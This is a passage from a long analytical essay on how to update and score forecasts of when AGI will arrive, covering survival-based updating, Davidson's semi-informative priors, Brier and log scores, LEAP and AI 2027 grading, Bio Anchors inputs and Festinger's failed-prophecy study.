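| The yearly chance is constant but unknown | 9.1% | 4.8% | End of 2056 | 20 |

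All three gave a 50% chance of no AGI by the end of 2036, so the miss doesn't favor any of them over the others, even though they now disagree by up to fifteen years.

If a forecast has an end date T and spreads probability evenly over the time before it, the expected remaining wait after t years without AGI is (T − t) ÷ 2, which falls to zero as t approaches T. People reason this way about a late train that must come before the station closes. The forecaster needs a real reason for the end date. If the end date is 2046 and that year passes without AGI, the forecast can't be updated, because it gave that outcome zero probability. 1 − F(t) is then zero, and the formula is undefined.

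If the predicted event has a known, constant chance p of happening each year, the expected wait is 1/p years, however long the forecaster has already waited. At 6.7% a year, that is about 15 years. The median wait is only about 10 years, because a few very long waits pull up the average. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the example of a radioactive particle, which is no closer to decaying after it has lasted a long time. Someone who holds this view can say "ten years away" every year for a century without contradicting themselves, although a century without the event would count against the 6.7% estimate.

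If the chance is constant but unknown, every empty year suggests that it is low. Ord supposes that the rate k could equally well be anything between zero and some maximum K. For each k the probability of still waiting at time t is e^(−kt), and averaging over all the values of k gives:

P(nothing by t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ Kt

For large t this is close to 1 ÷ Kt, so the chance of still waiting halves each time t doubles. After thirty years of waiting, the median further wait is about thirty more years. The median further wait grows because, as Ord writes, "the change is in the observer", not because the particle or the technology has become slower.

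The average remaining wait can also grow with the time already spent. *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take* considers projects whose completion times follow a power law, where the probability of taking longer than t is t^(−α). If α is above 1, the expected extra time after t years is t ÷ (α − 1). When α is 2, a project that has taken three years should take another three on average, and one that has taken six should take another six. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, which is one reason to quote medians.

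Ord shows that a forecaster can justify an endlessly growing wait only if the underlying rate of arrival might be arbitrarily close to zero. For someone certain that AGI has at least a 1% chance every year, the median wait levels off at about 69 years. The growth also disappears if the rate rises exponentially, even when nobody knows its scale. So people who think AI will speed up its own development enough to make the rate rise that way should not expect the wait to keep lengthening.

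### Davidson's forecast from failure alone

Tom Davidson worked through the unknown-chance case for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. The only news this person gets is a yearly update on how much effort is going into AI and whether AGI exists.

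The oldest method for such problems is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible yearly chance as equally likely at the start. After n failures it gives the next attempt a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2). Applied to AGI, it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson thought this absurd, since ambitious research rarely succeeds at once. He let the forecaster choose the first year's chance, 1/N, and how stubbornly to hold it:

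Chance in the next year after n empty years = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

The larger v is, the less each empty year lowers the estimate. Davidson calls this number "virtual successes". Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that when N is 100, a hundred empty years cut the yearly chance from 1/100 to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. As v grows without limit, the estimate stops changing, as if the yearly chance were known and constant. Davidson rejected that extreme because nobody should still believe in a chance of 1/300 a year after 10,000 years of failure, and he preferred a v between 0.5 and 1. When v is 1, the median wait is N + n − 1 years, so each empty year makes the remaining wait a year longer and moves the median date back two years. The third forecaster in the table above has an N of 11.

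After comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, Davidson put the chance of developing it in the first year of research at about 1/300. By 2020, 64 years without AGI had lowered the yearly chance only to 1/364. A forecaster who had started at 1/10 would have fallen to 1/74, a cut of about 86%. The long failure is strong evidence against the view that AGI would be easy, but it hardly changes the forecast of anyone who expected it to take centuries. Davidson concluded that "we've been trying for ages" is a poor argument that AGI is very unlikely soon.

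Calendar years may also be the wrong unit to count. Davidson tried a version that counts each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system as one attempt. A year in which that power doubles then contains about 70 attempts, and a year of 10% growth contains about ten. A year without AGI is therefore much stronger evidence when computing power is growing quickly than when it is growing slowly, but fast growth also brings more chances of success. Davidson's central probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years and 15% when he counted computing power. His overall figure, which combined several versions and gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, was 8%.

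He also calculated that this figure would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if no AGI had arrived by 2025. The survival formula implies that his forecast gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2025, because (0.08 − 0.036) ÷ (1 − 0.036) is about 0.046. Those years, which have now passed, accounted for nearly half of the original 8%.

Those years did pass without AGI, but 4.6% isn't a sensible forecast for someone who knows about recent AI progress, because the method deliberately ignores how capable AI has become. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, since AI systems were then so far from AGI. Now it probably makes them too low. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* makes a related objection to rules of the form "it has lasted this long, so it will last as long again". If someone knows roughly how long such things last, that knowledge belongs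 in the starting probabilities. Davidson's example is a building that has stood for a month, which nobody expects to come down a month later.

### Learning and postponing

A forecaster can move a predicted date later without learning from the years that passed without AGI. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a 50% probability to each of two hypotheses about AGI. If it is "near", it has a 20% chance of arriving in each year, and if it is "far", it has a 1% chance. (In the earlier example, these words stood for periods of time.) Five years then pass without AGI.

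A forecaster might start with a 50% probability that AGI is near, meaning a 20% chance of arrival each year, and a 50% probability that it is far, meaning a 1% chance each year. The probability of five years without AGI is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, if it is near, and 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, if it is far. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "near" should fall to 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.95), or about 26%, after those five years. If the forecaster only shifts the whole distribution five years later, the probability of "near" stays at 50%.

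| | End of 2026 | End of 2031, after learning | End of 2031, after only moving the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AGI is near | 50% | 26% | 50% |
| Chance of AGI in the next year | 10.5% | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Chance of AGI in the next five years | 36% | 21% | 36% |
| Median date | 2037 | 2071 | 2042 |

The length of a postponement can mislead a critic about who learned from a missed date. Here, the forecaster who learned has postponed AGI by 34 years, while the one who learned nothing has postponed it by five. A more revealing test is to compare the probability a forecaster gives for the next five years with the probability they gave for the last five. If it hasn't dropped, either they were certain of the rate all along or they have some other evidence.

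Other evidence can justify keeping a forecast unchanged after a missed date, if it is strong enough. In the example, the five empty years were about 2.9 times as probable under "far" as under "near". To stay at 50%, the forecaster has to point to something else that happened in those years, such as a jump in what AI agents can do, and argue that it was about 2.9 times as probable under "near" as under "far".

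The survival update and the learning are the same calculation if the forecaster put both hypotheses into the original distribution. Applying the formula F(m) = (1 + F(t)) ÷ 2 to the mixture also gives 2071. People often publish a curve without saying which hypotheses produced it, so readers can't tell which one a year without the predicted event should weaken. Ord is more explicit in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but he says that if scaling up hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that AGI needs further conceptual breakthroughs. Readers in 2035 can check whether he has become more confident that it does.

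Davidson applied the same reasoning to his own starting assumptions. Someone who in 1956 gave equal weight to a first-year chance of AGI of 1/10 and one of 1/100 should have weighted them 17% and 83% by 2020. If they had instead combined the 1/10 with a 20% suspicion that AGI was impossible, that suspicion should have risen to 67%. Davidson found such a large rise implausible and took it as a reason to start below 1/20. That is reasonable for somebody choosing assumptions in 2021, but anyone who believed in 1/10 in 1956 can't use the same argument to avoid the loss, because they would be replacing their failed prediction with one they never made.

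### How many misses it takes

Repeated misses count more heavily against a forecaster whose forecasts were more confident. Suppose someone gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving within five years, then makes the same forecast for each of the next two five-year periods, and misses all three times. If the probabilities were right, the chance of three misses was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Suppose another forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year for ten years, and it never arrives. If those probabilities were right, the chance of that was 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

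Multiplying the probabilities of the two misses doesn't require the misses to be independent. Whatever delayed AGI the first time may still be delaying it, but the forecaster knew about the first miss when making the second forecast and should already have lowered it to account for any lasting cause of delay. A forecaster who says 90% a third time is claiming either that they learned almost nothing from two misses or that strong new evidence has offset what they learned.

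If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the probability that it still hasn't arrived falls below 5% only after 29 years. Critics are right that a forecaster who gives this figure is hard to refute. But ten years without AGI are about 2.6 times as probable if the yearly chance is 1% as if it is 10%. That is a modest reason to prefer the lower figure, and it gets stronger with each further year without AGI.

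How unlikely Musk's run of missed predictions about Tesla was depends on what probability he meant by "about a year". If he meant a 50% chance within the year, the probability of seven misses in a row was 1 in 128, and if he meant 90%, it was 1 in 10 million. Either way, the record counts heavily against his forecasts, even though a forecast that is always one year away isn't contradictory in itself.

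Misses count separately only if the forecast periods don't overlap. A forecaster who publishes four updates in one year, all giving AGI a 90% chance by 2030, has one miss if 2030 passes without it. Critics also can't treat the misses of ten forecasters who all relied on the same trend as independent, because one mistake about the trend would make all ten wrong. They also have to allow for how they found their example. Among 1,000 perfectly calibrated people who each made three successive 90% forecasts, one should miss all three by bad luck, and that person will be easy to find afterwards.

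### The August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts are precise enough for this arithmetic. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the AC, on the assumption that work proceeds as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
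| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

November 2027 will be a weak test. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that no AC would exist by then, and Lifland gave between 50% and 90%, so the absence of an AC would favour Lifland by a likelihood ratio of less than 2 to 1. Kokotajlo's new median would be his old 75% point, which lies before April 2030, and he could still give an 80% chance of an AC by that April without having changed his mind.

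April 2030 will be a better test. Kokotajlo gave only a 10% chance that it would pass without an AC. Lifland's median comes three months earlier, so he gave that outcome slightly less than 50%. If there is no AC by then, that would favour Lifland's forecast by a little under 5 to 1, and a reader who had trusted the two equally should then give Lifland's about 80% of their trust. This wouldn't refute Kokotajlo's forecast, but it would be substantial evidence against it.

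Lifland's date would slip too. If January 2030 passes without an AC, his new median is his old 75% point, somewhere in the four decades before October 2070, and the chance of an AC by October 2070 falls from 90% to 80%. As with the invented forecaster in the first table, an early miss removes the years where the probability was concentrated and leaves the long tail. A critic may see the longer tail as a retreat into vagueness, but the AI Futures Project anticipated it when a reader of its blog asked whether another year of data should make the forecasts more certain. The project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty might spread over more years if the AC came to look further away.

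The 5 to 1 ratio applies to the August forecasts, which the forecasters have since changed. In November, Lifland and his colleagues all predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This presumably happens no earlier than the AC. If there has been no AC and no such slowdown by April 2030, Lifland's August forecast will look better than Kokotajlo's, but Lifland's November forecast will also have missed.

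## Scoring a long-range forecast before its date

Nobody can finish scoring an AGI forecast until AGI arrives or the last date in the forecast passes. In the meantime, a reader can score the same forecaster's predictions with earlier dates, such as those about test results and company revenues, or check the numbers that went into the forecaster's model. Scoring a probability requires a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and its outcome into a number.

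### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier loss = (p − outcome)²

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log loss = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is better for both. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and three forecasters state different probabilities for it. The table shows each forecaster's expected loss. The last column uses a simpler rule, the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome.

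| Stated probability | Average Brier loss | Average log loss | Average plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the forecaster who said 70% does best. The one who said 50% pays for being vague, and the one who said 99% pays more for being overconfident. Under the plain gap the overconfident forecaster wins, so people scored that way have a reason to round 70% up to certainty. The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they really believe. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If the true chance is q, the average loss from stating p is:

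q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only when p equals q.

Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier loss of 0.25, whatever happens. A forecaster who can tell events with a 90% chance from those with a 10% chance, and gives those probabilities, averages 0.09.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% both get a Brier score of about 1, but their log losses are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecast of 0% has an infinite log loss. If AGI arrives within Bouchard's decade, her forecast of "much less than 0.05%" will have a log loss of at least 7.6, compared with 0.9 for a forecast of 40%. If it doesn't arrive, her log loss will be almost zero, compared with 0.5 for the 40% forecast. The difference between two forecasters' log losses is the logarithm of the likelihood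 ratio between their forecasts, so adding these differences over many questions is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

### A 7% forecast and the Riemann hypothesis

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. One of his forecasts concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions with prizes offered by the Clay Mathematics Institute. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027, and he now called the estimate "woefully off".

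He doesn't say exactly which question he was answering. But he joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports on a matching question from that August and September. The question was how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, after working on it with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The event happened more than a year before the deadline, so the 7% forecast gets a Brier loss of (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86.

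| Forecast for 2027 | Brier loss if "yes" | Log loss if "yes" | Brier loss if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (a quarter of LEAP's experts gave this or less) | 0.94 | 3.5 | 0.001 |
| 7% (Todd) | 0.86 | 2.7 | 0.005 |
| 10% (LEAP's median expert) | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| 20% (a quarter of LEAP's experts gave this or more) | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The last column is there because some panelists read the question differently. According to the reference site MathWorld, the Clay Institute considers a solution only if mathematicians generally accept it and at least two years have passed since its publication in a qualifying outlet. Many of LEAP's low forecasters mentioned this wait and thought it made a "yes" by 2027 almost impossible, however good AI became. If a "yes" did require the institute's approval, the November proof would come too late and the 7% forecast would lose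 only 0.005. But the question is about solving a problem, and on the natural reading, somebody has now solved one. Those panelists' low forecasts partly reflected the institute's timetable, so they understate what the panelists thought AI could do.

Metaculus' stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), is still open. It requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the way, so the Riemann proof may never qualify, even after a journal publishes it.

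One outcome can't show that someone is badly calibrated. The proof is evidence that favours a forecaster who gave 50% over Todd by about 7 to 1, but it favours the median LEAP expert over him by only 1.4 to 1. Few of LEAP's experts did well either, since only about a tenth had given a probability of 44.5% or more.

The panelists also wrote down their reasons. Some low forecasters noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That was a fair starting point, but AI progress has since made it outdated. Others argued that the current kind of AI could apply known techniques but couldn't do creative mathematics, or that creative mathematics would require an entirely new architecture. Those arguments are now much harder to defend, and anyone who also used them to justify a late date for AGI has reason to revise that date.

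### Test scores, time horizons and revenue

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP's first three rounds, which drew on a panel of 339 experts. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. A quarter of the problems are at the level of a strong undergraduate, half need graduate training and a quarter need a specialist. The best model the panelists knew of had solved 19%. The next table compares the panel's forecast with the outcome and adds later questions from the same panel and a revenue forecast that Todd reports.

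| Milestone | Who forecast, and when | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | LEAP experts, summer 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | LEAP experts, November to December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80% time horizon | LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
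| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

A reader can judge the FrontierMath forecast four years early because it concerns the highest score anyone has reached. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Epoch AI's figures determine the result, although the rules allow an adjustment if a model's training data included the problems.

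The programming result is less impressive than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats the experts' forecast as a clear underestimate, since the figure they gave for 2030 was reached almost at once. But a reader of the report noted that the hard set had only 15 problems, so each is worth nearly seven percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three.

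METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that by 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had covered more than four-fifths of the rise that the experts expected by December. Todd did better here with a forecast of six hours, which he thought was on track in October.

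AI researchers made the largest miss. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, roughly 28 years too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that changing the wording can change the answers substantially. Too much optimism can't explain this error, since it would have made the date too early.

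Scoring the forecast requires the probability the researchers gave to a solution by November 2026, not just a median that was off by 28 years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent in earlier rounds gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts must use judgment both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves. If the combined curve had a constant yearly chance, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by November 2026 and a Brier loss of about 0.91. A curve with the same median but more probability in the early years would score better.

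### Forecasters who were nearly right

People who follow AI closely did better on some of the same measures. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. A year later, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
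|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

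Half of these forecasters expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical. OpenAI also announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. People who answered in January therefore had an easier job than those who answered in early December, so any comparison of forecasters needs the date of each answer.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier losses are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. The fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because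 OpenAI dropped that area from its list.

Older records are also mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at 352 AI researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones and judged that overall they had progress "just right". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Mathematics stands out again in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In 2022, experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but it reached that level in 2025.

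Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had done somewhat better, and that company leaders had mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. He wrote that anyone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. At the upper end, that rule triples the wait, so if it also held over longer periods, a leader's forecast of AGI in five years could mean fifteen.

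His comparison leans towards test scores and revenue, where AI did unusually well. It also compares central estimates with outcomes rather than scoring probabilities. The gap between superforecasters and experts should not count for much, since Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a record of forecasts that were too slow supports his case.

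He does criticize his own forecasts. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. LEAP asks for a 25th and a 75th percentile. If those are the ranges he means, a well-calibrated forecaster's ranges would contain the outcome only about half the time. Three out of five would then be a normal result, and the warning sign would be that both serious misses underestimated the pace of progress. He attributes them partly to having set many forecasts halfway between an older trend and a faster one that began in 2024, because the faster trend continued.

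### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a single scenario, so it has no probabilities to which a scoring rule could be applied. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo instead compared the pace of real progress with the scenario's. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. If a company in the scenario reaches some level of revenue after six months and a real company takes ten, the multiplier is 0.6.

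Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The 15 multipliers had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo thought less informative than what AI could do. They therefore averaged within each category, then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%, and reported "roughly 65%".

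Dividing the scenario's timings by the pace multiplier gives revised dates. The scenario begins in April 2025 and goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after the start. At 65% of that pace, this period would run from about 32 to 51 months after the start, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The two forecasters then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

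A note added in July raised the 65% estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Some of that rise is real, since revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario. But the group had also dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the poor SWE-Bench result, which would tend to raise the average. It also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which would tend to lower the average because they had mostly been on pace. To find out how much AI had sped up, someone would have to grade February again using August's list of measures.

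Forecasters who grade their own predictions face choices that outsiders might make differently. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on a graph the group had published by mistake. The first comparison is a fairer test of the model, though the graph is what readers saw in April 2025. The group also counted several descriptions of how companies train AI as correct, while admitting that they were already true when the scenario came out.

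The biggest argument was about "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI. The newsletter Second Thoughts called this the most important part of the scenario and pointed out that its score was only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the group had since lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so uplift had risen about as steeply as predicted, but from a lower starting point. The 17% score is therefore a misleading measure of speed, but the error remains, because the scenario depends on uplift reaching a high level by 2027 and, according to the August update, uplift is behind schedule. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the group was comparing its prediction with its own later guess.

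The graders do not seem to have been generous overall. For their headline figure, they chose to average by category, which gave a lower pace than averaging the individual predictions, and they published every result in a spreadsheet. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, put progress only about a month behind the scenario in autumn 2025, a more favorable assessment than the group's own. In August the group conceded that its mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, was "more of a miss".

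*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a different forecast of AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so readers can later check the verdicts as well as the forecast.

### Checking the inputs of Biological Anchors

Some forecasts come from a model whose inputs can be measured long before the forecast date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report Biological Anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. It also estimated how quickly the available computation was growing. The forecast date was when the available computation would reach the required amount.

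The growth figure was for "effective compute", which is the amount of physical computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. If companies train with twice as much computation and algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with measurements by Epoch AI:

| Growth per year | Assumed in 2020 | Measured |
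|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Physical computation | About 2.8 times (implied by the other two figures) | 3.6 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The error also compounds, so after five years effective compute would be about 230 times as large as the assumptions implied.

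If AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020, reaching it takes about 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. Correcting the growth rate alone therefore moves the forecast date from around 2042 to around 2032.

The actual recalculation used a later version of the model. In 2023 Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth measurements into that version and got 2030. So the better growth figures account for 13 years of the 23-year change, and Davidson's addition accounts for the other ten.

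Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, meaning that efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year. She then assumed slower progress, because she expected a broad system to be harder to improve than a narrow one with a clear test. Her adjustment increased the error, though even the unadjusted 1.7 was well below 3.0.

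These flaws could be found well before the 2050s. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than they did in the model. He also objected that using single values for the main inputs made the model too confident. It gave less than a 10% chance to AI arriving as early as is now typically forecast. Using a range for each input would have given early dates more weight, and so reduced the scoring penalty if one of those dates proves right.

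Correcting the growth rate doesn't confirm the 2030 date, because the date also depends on an estimate of how much computation AGI needs, which no measurement of growth can test.

A current forecast can be checked the same way. In August, Lifland and colleagues published a simple model with three inputs that predicts when the Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the model gives May 2028. It also implies that programmers will be about three times as fast in January 2027 and five times as fast in June. If the doubling time proves to be ten months, the date moves to early 2030.

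That would be a good early test if people agreed on how to measure the speed-up. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, with a known downward bias, while a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4 times. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 was a judgment between the two. Unless he names a measure beforehand, people will be able to dispute the result whether the forecast succeeds or fails.

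### The chess objection

A forecaster could get every milestone right and still be wrong about AGI. Bouchard made this point with chess, which computers mastered decades ago without AGI following, and the survey of 421 people gives it some support. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did only slightly better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it sooner, and the difference could easily be chance. One year of accuracy therefore gave no reason to prefer early or late dates.

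People who predict a late date for AGI can still expect fast progress on tests, because they may think the tests measure the wrong thing. This is one of the main differences between Lifland and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of seven tidy machine learning problems with quick feedback. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks running at once, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do that research.

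Milestones vary in how much they reveal. Chess was weak evidence either way, but solving a Millennium Prize Problem is stronger evidence for anyone who thought current AI lacked the originality to do it. Suppose such a person was 80% sure of that, and gave AI a 2% chance of solving one by 2027 if they were right and a 30% chance if they were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the Riemann proof should cut their confidence to about 21%. Their AGI date should then move according to how much it depended on this belief. If they also think AI can't learn on the job or handle long projects, the date may not move far.

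Milestones closer to paid work should be more informative. In the exchange with Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo argued that revenue reflects what AI can do in the real world and had exceeded his scenario's projections. The newsletter's writer answered that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but low compared with what the test scores would suggest, presumably because businesses find AI hard to fit into their work. These two claims can both be true. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and an AI that could do nearly all mental work would presumably have had one.

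The same writer first claimed that people who expect an explosion in AI abilities and people who expect a slower, messier process make the same predictions until AGI is almost here. Lifland objected that evidence should start to separate the two views earlier, and the writer changed "do not diverge" to "do not diverge much". If a typical milestone favours one view by only 1.2 to 1, it takes 13 independent milestones to reach odds of 10 to 1. Independent milestones are scarce, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others.

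## Telling reinterpretation from learning

A score measures how badly a forecast missed, but not how the forecaster responded. A forecaster who learns from a miss becomes less confident in the belief that produced the forecast, while one who reinterprets it changes what the prediction meant, or why it failed, so as to lose no confidence in that belief. The two can look alike from outside, because either forecaster may publish an explanation and a new date. Critics who compare AGI forecasters with doomsday groups are accusing the forecasters of reinterpretation, and they usually cite a book about a flying-saucer group in 1954.

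### The flying-saucer group

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own actions. The psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed the theory, thought people try to relieve this discomfort by changing whatever is easiest to change. A man who has given up his job to await the end of the world can't undo that, and he can't deny that the world is still there. It may be easier for him to find an explanation that lets him keep believing the prophecy. The explanation will feel more believable if other people accept it, so he also has a reason to recruit new believers.

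Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter applied this idea to religious groups in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). They expected a failed prophecy to make believers more fervent if five conditions were met. The believers had to hold the belief deeply, have acted on it in ways that were hard to reverse, and have fellow believers around them. The prediction had to be specific enough for events to refute it, and events had to refute it so plainly that the believers noticed.

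Their test case was the group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb who believed extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. The messages warned that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it struck. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined by pretending to believe. These infiltrators made up about a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

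On the night of 20 December the group waited at Martin's house for the saucers, having practised a password and removed all the metal from their clothes, but no saucers came. Early the next morning Martin wrote down a message, later known as the Christmas message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning most reporters away now contacted the press themselves. The psychologists took this as the result they had predicted, because the belief had survived and the group had begun to seek converts. In a passage that the history website Bunk reproduces, Festinger wrote that at least two people who had been mildly sceptical now seemed completely convinced.

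### What the archive showed

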